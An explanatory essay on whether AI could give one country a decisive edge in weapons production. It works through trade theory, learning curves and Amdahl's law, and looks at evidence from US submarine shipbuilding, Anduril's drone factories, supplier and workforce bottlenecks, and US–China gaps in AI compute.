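# Could AI give one country an absolute advantage in defence production, and would that intensify strategic competition?

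## What would an absolute advantage in defence production mean?

Defence production is the design, manufacture and upkeep of weapons, and a country's defence industrial base consists of the firms, workers, plants and suppliers that do this work. Some analysts think the country with the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could become able to build weapons far more cheaply and quickly than any rival. They also expect rivals who foresee this to compete harder, and perhaps more dangerously, to prevent it. Others think that rivals would soon gain the same capabilities, that a lack of factories and materials would stall the leader's progress, or that the lead would be less useful in war than it appears. Most of this disagreement is about facts, but some of it arises because economists and strategists use the word "advantage" differently.

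### Absolute and comparative advantage

A country has an absolute advantage in a good when it can make that good with fewer resources than another country needs. The idea goes back to Adam Smith's *An Inquiry into the Nature and Causes of the Wealth of Nations* (1776), which compares a kingdom to a household. A tailor buys shoes from the shoemaker because making them at home would cost more, and Smith thought a kingdom should likewise buy anything that foreigners make more cheaply. In his extreme example, Scotland could make good wine with hothouses and heated walls, but at about thirty times the expense of importing wine of equal quality. Smith added that the argument holds whether the foreigner's advantage is natural, like a climate, or acquired, like a craftsman's skill, so it would also apply to an advantage acquired through AI.

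A country can gain from trade even if it is better at making everything. David Ricardo's *On the Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* (1817) shows this with an example that economists still teach. In England, a quantity of cloth takes 100 workers a year to make and a quantity of wine takes 120. In Portugal, the same cloth takes 90 workers and the same wine takes 80. Portugal has an absolute advantage in both goods because it needs less labour to make each. It still gains by exporting wine and importing English cloth, because it gets more cloth that way than it would by using the same labour to make cloth. Portugal has a comparative advantage only in wine, meaning that it gives up less of other goods to make wine than England does. Comparative advantage determines what countries sell to each other, while absolute advantage affects how rich they are and is otherwise secondary in trade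 theory.

### Missiles and machine tools

Suppose that country A needs 100 hours of work to make a missile and 50 to make a machine tool, which cuts and shapes metal parts. Country B needs 200 hours for the missile and 60 for the tool. A is better at both. But A could make two tools in the time it takes to make a missile, while B could make 3.3, so B gives up more tools for each missile it makes. With free trade, B would make tools and buy its missiles from A. If a missile trades for 2.5 tools, B works 150 hours to get a missile that would have taken it 200 hours to make, and A works 100 hours to get tools that would have taken it 125.

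Military rivals do not trade this way. A will not sell missiles to a state it may have to fight, and B would be foolish to depend on them if it did, so B builds its own at 200 hours each. If AI cuts A's missiles from 100 hours each to 25, B must spend eight hours to match each hour of A's. If both countries put a million hours a year into missiles, A's output rises from 10,000 to 40,000 while B's stays at 5,000. B would need eight million hours to keep level, and the extra seven million could otherwise have produced about 117,000 machine tools.

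| Case | A's hours per missile | A's hours per tool | Tools A gives up per missile | Hours B spends to match one of A's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 100 | 50 | 2 | 2 |
| AI improves missile production only | 25 | 50 | 0.5 | 8 |
| AI improves all production equally | 25 | 12.5 | 2 | 8 |

The bottom row matters most. If AI makes A four times as productive at everything, A still gives up two tools to make a missile. Comparative advantage is unchanged, so Ricardo's reason for A to make missiles and B to make tools still holds. But B is four times worse off in a missile race than it was before. Absolute advantage, which trade theory sets aside, is what matters between rivals who must each arm themselves.

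That row is probably also closer to how AI would work than the one above it, although no technology improves every industry equally. Many economists class AI as a general-purpose technology, which, like electricity, changes many industries but takes years of complementary changes to pay off. AI is also dual-use, meaning it has both civilian and military uses. For example, software that helps an engineer design a car part can also help design a missile part.

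The example counts only hours of work, but a real missile also needs explosives, metals, electronics and test ranges, and AI may do little to make those cheaper. Size also matters, because if B can put eight times as many hours into missiles as A, it can match A's output even after A's improvement. Even without trade, a country that makes more missiles has to give up other goods. Machine tools equip next year's missile plants, so a country that gives up 3.3 of them for each missile it makes now reduces its capacity to make missiles later.

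Adam Smith opposed most restrictions on imports, but he made an exception for defence. He supported the Navigation Act, which reserved much of Britain's shipping trade for British vessels and crews. He accepted that the Act made England somewhat poorer, but still thought it perhaps the wisest of England's commercial regulations, because defence is "of much more importance than opulence" and the Act aimed to reduce the naval power of Holland, the only country whose navy could endanger England.

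Governments now apply the same reasoning to computer chips, batteries and data centres, paying to build at home what others could supply better and more cheaply, according to *When national security trumps comparative advantage* (Chan, 2026), an opinion piece in the Hong Kong edition of China Daily, a Chinese state newspaper. Chan blames the United States for starting this, as one would expect from the outlet, but the description of what governments are doing does not depend on that blame.

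### How arms markets differ from ordinary ones

In an ordinary market, a firm that halves its costs can undercut its competitors, take their customers and grow, but a missile maker that does so has to wait for a government to order more missiles. Hartley (2023) points out in *The Economics*, a chapter on arms industries, that only governments buy combat aircraft, missiles, tanks and warships. For some weapons, such as American, British and French nuclear-powered submarines, the only customer is the national government. Economists call a market with a single buyer a monopsony. The buyer can do much more than bargain over price. Hartley (2018) notes in *Knowns and unknowns* that a government can use its buying power to determine how large the arms industry is, who owns it and which firms enter or leave. High-technology weapons often have few sellers too, ranging from a single domestic firm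 to a handful.

In *Defence Acquisition and Procurement*, Ron Smith (2022) adds that the same government often pays for the research, decides which foreigners may buy the result, helps to sell it to them and sometimes owns the company. Competition is correspondingly limited. In 2021 the US Department of Defense awarded 90 per cent of its contracts through competition, but these made up only 52 per cent of its spending. For major weapons systems, the rate ranged from 15 to 40 per cent. The consultant John Driessnack concludes that analysts should stop comparing this market with commercial ones, and models the department as a single firm.

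A fall in cost leads to more weapons only through a budget decision, and arms budgets have a poor record of delivering promised savings. Major weapons tend to arrive late, over budget and short of their performance targets. Ron Smith attributes part of this to a "conspiracy of optimism" that arises without any coordination. The politician wants an announcement, the military wants the weapon, the official has a budget to spend and the firm wants the contract, so they all have reason to underestimate cost and time. They will have the same reasons to overestimate what AI can save.

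Production runs are also short, because each state that wants its own supply keeps its own plants, and its armed forces want a limited number of aircraft or ships. Forces also keep these for a long time. The B-52 bomber entered service in 1955, and the US Air Force hopes to fly it until 2050. A country's strength in such weapons depends on decades of production, so even a large productivity lead would take years to affect it. The effect would come much sooner for missiles and small drones, which forces use up quickly in war.

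The last difference is that a country judges its missile stock against its rival's, whereas cheaper shoes benefit the wearer whatever the neighbours pay for theirs. If AI cut the cost of missiles to a quarter in both A and B, each could have four times as many for the same effort, but neither would have gained an advantage over the other.

### The learning curve

Short runs matter because manufacturers get better with practice. The learning curve is the fall in unit cost as a producer's cumulative output grows. T. P. Wright, director of engineering at the aircraft maker Curtiss-Wright, gave the classic account in a 1936 article. Colasuonno's US Air Force thesis, *An Analysis of Progress Curve Conceptual Advances and Progress Curve Uses* (1967), restates Wright's formula as Y = aXᵇ, where X is the number of aircraft built so far, Y is the average hours of labour per aircraft, a is the hours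 the first one took, and b is a negative number that sets how steeply the curve falls. Each time X doubles, Y drops by the same percentage. Wright found that the cost of materials and overheads fell too, and assumed no major design changes along the way. Later analysts often applied the formula to the cost of each successive unit instead of the average. Defence cost analysts still use such curves routinely, as Ahern and Ritschel (2025) note in a paper on military aircraft.

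If unit cost falls by 15 per cent with each doubling of cumulative output, a tenfold increase in that output, or about 3.3 doublings, cuts unit cost by about 42 per cent (0.85^3.3 ≈ 0.58). Later gains are harder to achieve because each doubling takes twice as many additional units as the one before, from one more aircraft for the first doubling to 512 for the tenth. At this rate, country A would have to build about 370 times as many missiles as it had already built to get from 100 hours down to 25 by practice alone. Few weapons programmes ever gain that much experience, so the example assumes that AI can deliver an improvement that few programmes could achieve through practice.

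Learning can also enlarge a lead. Suppose that A and B start with equal experience and A then builds eight times as many missiles. That puts A three doublings ahead and lowers its unit cost by a further 39 per cent relative to B's, so B needs thirteen hours, rather than eight, to match one of A's. Calculations like this underlie the worry about a "decisive economic advantage". *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a study for the American research organisation RAND, uses the term for an economic lead that reinforces itself until the follower cannot restore the balance.

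Wright had little data to support the curve, covering fewer than 150 aircraft in one case and fewer than 40 in another. *Learning by New Experiences* (Mishina, 1999) examines a much larger body of evidence, from the Boeing plant in Seattle that built the B-17 bomber in the Second World War. The first five production aircraft, in September 1941, took an average of 142,837 hours of direct labour per airframe. By August 1944 the figure was 15,316. A standard learning curve fitted to the data gives a fall in labour hours of about 28 per cent with each doubling of cumulative output.

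Labour hours fell by 89 per cent, but the price the government paid fell by only 40 per cent, from $242,200 to $144,824. This was mainly because materials made up most of an aircraft's total cost, and partly because Boeing greatly improved the aircraft in the meantime. So even if AI removed nine-tenths of the labour from making a weapon, its price might fall by much less.

Mishina also doubts that accumulated experience explains the fall. The reasons Wright gave, such as more proficient workers and better tooling, are nearly the same as those Adam Smith gave for the efficiency of dividing labour among ten workers in a pin factory. Smith held that a larger scale of production makes this division possible, so scale may have been the cause at Boeing too. And when Boeing cut output in late 1944, hours per airframe went back up. *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?* (Lafond, Greenwald and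 Farmer, 2020) tested the question on a far wider set of American war production, including cost data on more than 500 products. The war made this test possible because military need, not falling prices, drove orders. Experience accounted for about half of the fall in costs and a general improvement over time for the other half, with large differences between products. At Ford, the labour needed for an armoured car kept falling after monthly output had passed its peak, the reverse of what happened at Boeing.

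Colasuonno reports an old Boeing study which found that thorough planning and tooling before production starts make the first unit cheaper and the learning curve flatter, because less remains to improve. Assembly by hand also improves faster with practice than machining does. If AI helps mainly with planning, tooling and automation, A's advantage would appear early and grow more slowly with volume than the thirteen-to-one figure suggests.

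### Three claims, and the steps between them

Writers on AI and military power often conflate three claims. The first is that AI will make production cheaper, so that a country gets more of the weapons it already knows how to build. The second is that AI will make weapons better, perhaps so much better that a rival cannot counter them. The third is that AI will give one country dominance over its rivals. For example, *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) uses "decisive strategic advantage", the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a lead large enough to allow complete world domination, as a heading for new weapons of mass destruction, defences against such weapons, crippling cyberattacks and "an explosion in production capacity". The last is about quantity, while the others are about new abilities. Whether any of them would bring domination is a separate question.

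Better weapons are not reliably cheaper. Ahern and Ritschel observe that rising costs have plagued military aircraft programmes, and a country could easily use AI to design an excellent aircraft but be able to afford very few of them. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which is sceptical of the case for racing to build AI as capable as people, distinguishes producing more weapons from producing better ones. If military strength depends mainly on having large numbers of the most important weapons, such as drones, slow progress in robotics is a reason to doubt that AI could bring dominance through manufacturing, at least in the short term. AI could also bring dominance through new kinds of weapon or much better strategic decisions.

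Building missiles in fewer hours also doesn't determine who wins. *The LLM Mirage* (2026) argues that strategic advantage depends on exchange ratios, with the advantage going to the side that can destroy its rival's forces for a fraction of what the rival spends to defend or replace them. By that measure, the eight-to-one ratio may be the wrong comparison. If B can fool A's 25-hour missile with a decoy that takes ten hours to build, B doesn't need to match A missile for missile, and each missile A wastes took more hours to build than the decoy. If the missile instead sinks a ship that took B a million hours to build, the exchange would have favoured A even before AI, when the missile took 100 hours.

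A country also has to be able to use what its factories deliver. Ron Smith takes his definition of military capability from Britain's National Audit Office, under which a tank counts as a capability only when it has a trained crew who can communicate with others on the battlefield, meet the threats they face and keep the vehicle in repair. Armed forces often receive new equipment before they know what to do with it, and then take a long time to learn. Heitzenrater, Frelinger and colleagues (2026), in a RAND report on AI and warfare, think that the US military might have to change important parts of how it operates to benefit from AI.

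To get from cheaper production to dominance, then, each of these has to hold:

1. AI cuts the cost or time of the whole weapon, including materials, assembly and testing as well as design.
2. The country that leads in AI has the factories, materials and skilled workers to use it, or can get them quickly.
3. The lead lasts long enough, against copying, theft and the rival's own progress, for the country to build up a much larger stock of weapons.
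4. The government orders the extra weapons, and the armed forces can crew, supply and use them.
5. The resulting force can defeat what the rival actually has, including cheap countermeasures and, for the great powers, nuclear weapons.

If each of the five steps had an 80 per cent chance of happening, and the steps were independent, the chance of all five would be about one in three. The steps are not really independent, since AI good enough to transform a factory would probably also help to train crews and plan supplies. A radically new weapon might also bypass some of the steps, because a country may need only a few such weapons. But B's government cannot wait to find out. If it hears that A expects to build missiles in 25 hours, it has to base next year's budget on a guess about all five steps, and guessing too low could do it far more harm than guessing too high.

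## Which parts of making weapons can AI speed up, and what has it done so far?

For AI to bring dominance through cheaper production, it first has to cut the cost or time of making a whole weapon, from first design to finished product. It has already sped up some parts of that work by factors of hundreds or thousands, but most of those parts are small, so production as a whole can still be slow. American shipyards, where the Navy has made one of its largest efforts to use AI in production, have recently built attack submarines at about half the rate the Navy wants.

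### The share of the work that AI reaches

Suppose that AI affects a share s of a weapon's cost, divides that part by k and leaves the rest unchanged. The new cost, as a fraction of the old, is (1 − s) + s/k. If s is 30 per cent and k is 10, the weapon costs 0.7 + 0.03, or 73 per cent of what it did before. Computer engineers call this formula Amdahl's law and use it to work out how much faster a program runs when one part of it is sped up.

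| Share of cost that AI reaches | New cost if that share becomes 2 times cheaper | 10 times cheaper | 1,000 times cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 95% | 91% | 90% |
| 30% | 85% | 73% | 70% |
| 50% | 75% | 55% | 50% |
| 80% | 60% | 28% | 20% |

If AI improves only the work that accounts for 30 per cent of the cost, a thousandfold improvement saves only about three percentage points more of the total cost than a tenfold one. Applying AI to more of the work saves far more.

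In the earlier example, AI cut the time country A needs to build a missile from 100 hours to 25. If AI makes the tasks it helps with ten times faster, those tasks would have to make up about 83 per cent of the work to save that much time. If they made up only 30 per cent, the missile would still take A 73 hours. Country B, which needs 200 hours, would then have to spend 2.7 hours to match each of A's, up from two before AI but far fewer than the eight in the earlier example.

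The formula also works for time, but only along the longest chain of steps that must happen in sequence. If a hull has to wait ten months for a valve, planning the paintwork in a day doesn't bring the launch forward.

There is good reason to expect more from AI than this arithmetic suggests, because a tool that only office staff use can still save work on the factory floor. A design with fewer parts takes less time to assemble, and a better schedule leaves fewer welders waiting for steel. So s can be larger than the share of work that AI does itself. If that is happening, factories should deliver more, which makes deliveries better evidence than planning hours saved.

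### Research and design

Much of a weapons designer's work is predicting how a design will behave before anyone builds it, for example how air will flow around a missile. AI can learn from past simulations and experiments, then make new predictions much faster. *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025), a paper from the American nuclear weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, collects some of the largest gains. FourCastNet, an AI weather model, runs 45,000 times faster than conventional simulation, according to its developers. If computer speeds doubled every 18 months, faster computers alone would not deliver the same gain until about 2045. The paper treats weather simulation as representative of the complex simulations that modern weapons depend on. In materials science, AI helped researchers find nearly 400,000 new stable inorganic compounds, compared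 with a usual rate of about 2,500 a year.

These figures measure computation. The compounds are stable according to calculations, but anyone who wants to make armour from one still has to produce it in quantity and test it by shooting at it. The paper's broader argument is strong for problems whose answers are easy to check. Hiring half a dozen experts to find one promising new way to break a code might cost about a million dollars. AI agents can generate and test a thousand ideas in minutes for a few hundred dollars, so it hardly matters if almost all of them fail. The Los Alamos paper puts the design of shaped charges, which focus an explosion to pierce armour, in the same class. That is right only as far as designers can trust the simulation, since firing a real charge takes time and money.

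Faster design would take a long time to make a difference to the largest weapons. The US Navy is exploring AI-assisted design for its next attack submarine, according to Shephard's *US Navy weighs “Super Intelligence” role in designing a quieter SSN(X)* ("Super Intelligence" is the US administration's name for AI). The Navy expects to order the first boat from 2040, and at today's building speeds it would be ready around 2050. Faster design might bring the order forward, but construction would still take nine or ten years.

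AI could help sooner by letting designers finish before construction starts. The Navy ordered six Constellation-class frigates before completing the basic and functional design, according to Oakley (2026), *Navy and Coast Guard Shipbuilding*, testimony for the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress. More than three years after construction began, the functional design was only 87 per cent complete, and the Navy then cancelled four of the six ships. Commercial shipbuilders typically design and deliver large, complex ships within about four years of signing a contract, while Navy programmes commonly take more than a decade to deliver a new ship.

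Better drawing tools would therefore address a known cause of delay. But the commercial builders' main advantage is that they finish the design first, which the Navy could do without AI. GAO's *Beyond Business as Usual* (2026) reports that since 1990 the costliest American weapon programmes have wasted billions of dollars while often failing to deliver anything usable. AI could save more money by helping officials spot bad projects early than by helping engineers finish them faster.

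### Software

AI can help most where the whole product is digital. An AI agent can write code, run it, read the errors and try again within minutes, without waiting for materials or machines. Rewriting an existing program suits AI especially well, because the old program shows what the new one should do, and engineers can run both and compare the results. In a civilian example of such a rewrite, the software company GitHub (2026) announced in August 2026 that the command-line version of Copilot, its AI programming assistant, now ran on new core software written in the language Rust and was significantly faster as a result. The part that users see in the terminal stayed in another language, TypeScript.

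AI should help most with software that is less closely tied to the weapon, such as simulators, planning tools and the programs that run a factory. It should help less with a new weapon's own software, which often has no older program to serve as a guide. The code for a new missile, for example, has to work with a seeker and a motor that other engineers are still changing, and nobody can be sure it does until they test it on the hardware.

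In Ukraine, programmers have shortened a different part of the process, the time it takes to get technology into combat. *Constraint Breeds Lethality* (Ruzic, 2026), an article published by the US Army War College, describes developers who work close to combat units and send out updates under fire. Ukraine's Brave1 programme moves civilian technology, including AI vision systems, into combat within weeks, while Western defence programmes typically take five to ten years from concept to deployment. Ruzic attributes Ukraine's speed to the threat to the country's existence, which makes people accept risks and rules that they would reject in peacetime. Faster coding would do little to speed up a Western programme that then spends years getting approval.

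### Testing and certification

AI could help testers choose which trials to run, replace some of them with simulation, and draft the documents that officials need before they approve a weapon. But simpler changes can also save time, and it may be better to remove a paperwork requirement than to use AI to meet it faster. *U.S. Submarine Industrial Base Cuts Delays by 40%* (Gossrow, 2026) reports that the US Navy has cut the time it takes to certify suppliers by up to 60 per cent in some areas. The figure comes from Vice Admiral Rob Gaucher, who runs the Navy's submarine programmes and had ordered a 75 per cent cut as part of an effort to remove administrative barriers.

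Physical tests are harder to shorten. A new submarine has to be tested at sea. Each missile test uses up a missile and needs a target and a range with clear airspace. If good simulations cut the number of test shots from twenty to ten, the programme might save a year, but the remaining ten would each still need a slot at the range. Some weapons take far longer. Even modest changes to an American nuclear warhead typically take a decade, according to Generous and colleagues.

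The average time for the Pentagon's most expensive programmes to deliver a capability rose to more than twelve years in 2026, according to GAO's annual review, as reported in Army Times' *Pentagon’s top new weapons programs are 12 years behind schedule* (2026). (Despite the headline, twelve years is the total time, not the delay.) The Pentagon has a faster route that should take five years, but GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) found that some programmes entered it with technologies that were not ready, which delayed delivery. In a January report on the Navy, GAO (2026) repeated its view that marginal changes to how the Navy buys ships are unlikely to improve results much. Adding an AI tool to the existing process could easily be one of those marginal changes.

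### Building submarines

In December 2025, the US Navy began its largest attempt to use AI in production. It is paying the American data-analysis company Palantir $448 million for Ship OS, software that combines data from shipyards' and suppliers' separate systems and looks for bottlenecks. The Navy needs the help because its ships now take much longer to build. *Challenges Facing the Navy's and Coast Guard's Shipbuilding Programs* (Labs, 2026), testimony for the Congressional Budget Office, reports that yards took five or six years to build a submarine or destroyer in the 2000s and now take nine or ten. For the past two years they have produced an average of 1.1 attack submarines a year, although the Navy ordered two a year for most of the past decade.

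In an early trial at the shipbuilder General Dynamics Electric Boat, Ship OS cut the time to plan a submarine production schedule from 160 hours of manual work to under ten minutes, according to the U.S. Navy's *Navy Invests $448 Million in AI and Autonomy to Accelerate Shipbuilding* (2025). However, the Navy was announcing its own investment and did not explain how the time saving was measured.

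*Palantir's Mike Gallagher* (2025), TBPN Digest's summary of an interview with Palantir's head of defence, reports that what appears to be the same planning job took four full-time staff a total of 160 hours a week. From that baseline, the saving would be about 8,300 hours a year. But American yards put nearly 29 million hours into building submarines in 2026, according to Gossrow, so the saving is about 0.03 per cent of the total. A hundred savings of that size would come to about 3 per cent.

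A better schedule could save far more labour than that. If it made the other 29 million hours 5 per cent more productive, it would save about 1.45 million hours, or roughly 175 times what the planners save. This is the strongest case for Ship OS. Deliveries will eventually show whether it is right, but not yet, because a boat takes nine years to finish and the yards got the software a year ago. If two more boats arrive on time around the end of 2026, the yards will have delivered four new attack submarines in 14 months, but work on all four began long before Ship OS. Hours per boat would be a better early measure. Total construction hours rose from 22 million to nearly 29 million in a year, which shows that yards are putting in more labour but doesn't measure how much each hour achieves.

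The evidence did not improve much in the first few months. The Navy's May 2026 shipbuilding plan relied on the same early trials, according to Army Recognition's *U.S. Navy Deploys Artificial Intelligence System*. The plan aims for two attack submarines and one larger ballistic missile submarine a year by 2031. The Navy intends to extend Ship OS to more yards and suppliers by the end of 2026.

The contract's terms suggest more modest expectations. Breaking Defense's *Navy, Palantir unveil ShipOS in a bid to boost nuclear sub production* (2025) reports that Palantir's pay depends heavily on results, and that officials gave the example of cutting a particular valve's delivery time from twelve months to ten. That 17 per cent cut would be more useful than making a planning job run 960 times faster, because a missing valve can delay a submarine. Jason Potter, then the Navy's acting head of acquisition,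 told DefenseScoop that the aim was to make a hard job "a little bit easier". After two years, the shipbuilders and suppliers are supposed to start paying for the software themselves. Their decision will be a good test of its value, since they know best how much it has saved them.

### Building drones

A company building a factory from scratch can design the weapon and the factory together. Anduril, an American maker of autonomous weapons, is trying this at its Arsenal-1 plant in Ohio. The plant's first product is the Fury, an uncrewed jet that will fly alongside piloted fighters. Production began in March 2026, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Look Inside Anduril’s New Factory as Collaborative Combat Aircraft Production Begins*, and the Air Force chose the aircraft for production in June.

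Anduril says the line has the capacity to make up to 150 aircraft a year, according to IMPO's *Anduril's First Fury Aircraft Rolls Off the Line at Ohio Facility*. The first aircraft came off the line in July, when the main building was unfinished and a second was still a shell, according to WYSU's *Anduril celebrates first military drone to come off Pickaway County production line* (2026). The company started production three months ahead of its original target, which is unusual in this industry, but the number of aircraft it delivers in 2027 will be much better evidence of what the factory can do.

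Much of that speed seems to come from the aircraft's simpler design. Particle.news' *Anduril Starts Production of Fury Combat Drone at New Ohio Factory*, a summary of press reports, describes an aircraft built around aluminium parts and commercial components. Anduril may well have used AI to design the aircraft and plan the production line, but a company doesn't need AI to choose parts that are easy to buy and assemble.

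Anduril now wants to apply its methods to submarines. Harper (2026), in *White House, Anduril announce plans for new ‘software-defined’ shipyard*, describes a Maryland plant, Arsenal-2, that will help build attack submarines. Gomes and Tiwary (2026), in *Anduril, US Navy invest $6.6 billion to boost submarine parts production*, report that Anduril will provide $3.7 billion of the money. The $6.6 billion total is almost fifteen times the price of the Ship OS contract, which suggests that even a "software-defined" shipyard needs a great deal of money for things other than software.

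The supply of drones has grown quickly during the war in Ukraine. Britain delivered 10,000 drones to Ukraine in 2024 and 100,000 in 2025, according to a British minister cited by Ruzic. Shipyards have never increased their output nearly that fast. But these figures count deliveries, and larger orders could explain the rise without any change in how workers make each drone.

According to Ruzic, the makers of the Lancet, a Russian drone that crashes into its target and explodes, also gave up technical sophistication to make it easier to produce in large numbers. Each one costs $30,000 to $35,000, and when operators ask for more range or a bigger warhead, the manufacturer responds within weeks. Some Lancets carry smuggled Western computer modules so that they can steer themselves to a target. This use of AI may make each drone more likely to hit, but it doesn't make the drone cheaper to build.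 Press reports about "AI drones" often confuse AI that improves a weapon with AI that makes it cheaper to produce.

### Suppliers

The US submarine programme has about 27,000 suppliers, and late parts can hold up construction, so software that warns of delays early or finds another firm to make a part could be very valuable. In the most dramatic example, which comes from Palantir, one supplier cut the time it took to process a bill of materials (the list of everything that goes into a product) from 200 hours to 12 seconds, according to TBPN Digest. It is unclear from the summary how often the supplier does this job or whether its parts now arrive any sooner.

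AI can't easily make up for a lack of suppliers. Labs told Congress that about 70 per cent of the suppliers of critical submarine components have no competitor. Trouble at one of these firms could delay a submarine, and the firm may also struggle to expand if the Navy orders more ships. AI could help a new firm enter the business, for example by turning old paper drawings into instructions for modern machines. The new firm would still have to buy the machines, hire people to run them and pass the Navy's tests.

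### Maintenance

Repairing a submarine adds to the available fleet much sooner than building a new one. AI can help by predicting which parts will fail, so that a yard can order replacements before the boat arrives. The U.S. Navy is also making more use of digital twins, computer models of individual ships that engineers use to estimate wear and plan repairs. The Navy says that in a trial at Portsmouth Naval Shipyard, which maintains submarines, Ship OS cut material reviews from weeks to less than an hour. As with the planning figure, it did not say how it measured this.

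Maintenance has improved a great deal, and the results cover whole submarines. According to Gossrow, delays totalled 1,400 days in the 2024 fiscal year, 800 in 2025 and 500 so far in 2026. These are the Navy's own figures, but they count days a submarine was late, which matter much more than hours of paperwork. Every attack submarine in maintenance at the Pearl Harbor and Portsmouth yards is now on or ahead of schedule, although the Navy had already moved the schedule back for some of them.

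AI probably accounts for little of this reduction, most of which seems to have come from ordinary management. Two-thirds of it came in the 2025 fiscal year, which ended in September, before the Navy launched Ship OS. Gaucher credited stocks of spare parts that the Navy had built up over three years, quicker ways of getting money to suppliers, and the merging of hundreds of small contracts into a handful of larger ones. AI may have helped at Portsmouth, and it may contribute more in future.

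The shipyards themselves are a further limit. Better planning can get more use out of an old dry dock, but the dock still can't take two submarines at once. The Navy's four public shipyards also have outdated equipment and buildings in poor condition. Rebuilding them could take more than 50 years and cost over $200 billion, according to GAO's *Rebuilding the Navy's Shipyards*.

### Materials and skilled workers

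As an illustration, suppose that a missile costs $1 million and AI cuts $300,000 of that to $30,000. The missile now costs $730,000, and a budget that used to buy 100 missiles can buy about 137. But if the country's explosives plant can fill only 110 warheads a year, the country gets 110 missiles. The formula for cost assumes that the producer can get as much of every other input as it wants, but a scarce input limits production however cheap the rest becomes. The price of the scarce input may also rise as weapon makers compete for it, which would cancel part of the saving.

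Production of explosives and rocket propellant is hard to expand quickly. Plants have to keep dangerous processes well apart, and the propellant in a solid-fuel rocket motor takes days to set. AI can improve a plant's scheduling and might find a propellant recipe that sets faster. The armed forces would want to test the new recipe thoroughly, because an unstable propellant can kill the people who store it.

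AI may be able to do more for castings, the metal parts that a foundry makes by pouring molten metal into moulds. If a foundry scraps three castings in ten, and AI helps it control temperatures well enough to scrap only one in ten, it gets 29 per cent more good castings from the same furnaces. To increase output further, it needs more furnaces.

Rare earths, a group of metals used in the strong magnets of guidance systems and electric motors, are so alike chemically that refiners need long series of tanks to separate them. If AI found a good magnet that doesn't need rare earths, it could remove this bottleneck. But someone would still have to build a plant to make the magnet, and weapon designers would have to prove that it works in each type of missile.

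Arms companies are mostly responding to these limits by expanding capacity. *The SIPRI Top 100 Arms-producing and Military Services Companies, 2025* (Guiberteau Ricard, Tian and colleagues, 2026) found that at least 39 of the 100 largest have recently expanded, are expanding or plan to expand.

Skilled workers are the scarcest input in American shipbuilding. Labs thinks workforce problems are probably the largest recent cause of delay, as a generation of experienced workers retires and yards struggle to hire and keep new ones. Oakley lists welders, pipefitters and machinists among the trades in short supply. Low pay is a major reason, since new workers can earn similar wages in less demanding jobs. When one yard raised its wages with the Navy's help, a nearby yard that builds ships for the Coast Guard lost several workers to it in two weeks. Some of the Navy's spending has therefore only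 moved workers between yards that build ships for the government.

The Navy also plans to raise the share of shipbuilding done outside the main yards from about 10 per cent to 50 per cent, according to Army Recognition. This lets builders hire in more places, but Oakley warns that many suppliers are short of workers and space too. The Pentagon has invested more than $10 billion in the submarine industry since 2018, but GAO still finds it difficult to measure how much this has helped the Pentagon meet its goals.

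AI could also help here less directly, by teaching new welders faster or guiding them through unfamiliar jobs. In the 2000s, American yards built submarines and destroyers in about 40 per cent less time than they do now, with experienced workers and without modern AI. If AI could give a second-year worker the judgement of one with twenty years in the yard, it would probably speed up shipbuilding more than any of the planning tools.

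### Would robots change the arithmetic?

All this assumes people will keep doing most of the physical work. If AI could control robots that weld pipes and fit valves in cramped compartments, s would be much larger. If s rose from 30 to 80 per cent, a tenfold saving on that share would cut the cost of a weapon to 28 per cent of its old level, close to the fourfold cut in the example of A and B. Anyone who expects capable robots soon therefore has good reason to doubt that today's small gains are a reliable guide to future ones.

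A tenfold saving is optimistic for physical work, though. A robot that welds at a person's pace but never stops does the work of about four people on 40-hour weeks. If it costs as much per year as one worker, k is about 4, and with s at 80 per cent the weapon costs 40 per cent of what it did. That would still be a large change in an industry where costs usually rise.

Today's robots are best at repetitive work. Car makers have used them for decades to weld bodies and spray paint, because a car plant makes the same movements hundreds of thousands of times. A shipyard that finishes one or two submarines a year rarely repeats a job often enough to justify the cost of programming a robot for it. AI could change this by letting robots take on a new task from a drawing or a demonstration, without a specialist programming every movement.

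Anduril's Arsenal-1 plant doesn't yet show that flexible robots can replace people in aircraft assembly. Its Fury line began with 22 workstations, about 30 trained workers and little fixed automation, according to Particle.news. The company planned to make about 50 aircraft a year at first and to reach about 150 by adding shifts, and so hiring more people. This is only weak evidence against robots, because so few aircraft would not repay much conventional automation, and Anduril wanted a line it could quickly rearrange for other products. Still, it suggests that in early 2026 Anduril found people the better choice for assembling an aircraft, even though it had good reason to use flexible robots, specialised in autonomous machines and could equip the new plant as it liked.

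Even very good robots would not remove every delay. Propellant would still take as long to set and castings as long to cool, and the Navy would want proof that a robot's welds hold at depth before trusting a crew to them. But robots could help build more foundries and explosives plants, and perhaps more robots, which would raise the limits on production. A country would have to build the first large batch of robots with the factories and workers it already has.

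## Does the country with the best AI also have the factories?

American companies currently make the most capable AI models and own most of the world's computing power for AI, but China has far more of the civilian industry needed to mass-produce weapons. If the first capable robots have to be built in existing factories, China is in a better position to build them. America's lead in AI would then be most useful if AI could create industrial capacity quickly, or if allies made their factories available.

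### AI models and computing power

Chinese AI models are several months behind American ones. In April 2026 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged that DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading Chinese model, was about eight months behind the frontier. NDTV reports that Britain's AI Security Institute puts the best Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, four to seven months behind.

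The gap in computing power is much wider. The American research organisation Epoch AI estimates in *Geopolitics of AI* that 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, including the chips China makes itself. Huawei, a leading Chinese maker of AI chips, will probably produce less than 4 per cent as much computing power in 2026 as the American company Nvidia. Without foreign memory chips, that figure could fall to about 1 per cent by 2028. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

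Smuggling makes China's total uncertain. Epoch AI's middle estimate is that smuggled chips made up about a third of it by the end of 2025, but the number smuggled could be less than half or more than double that estimate. Counting by owner gives a similar result. Chinese companies held just over 5 per cent of the world's total at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*.

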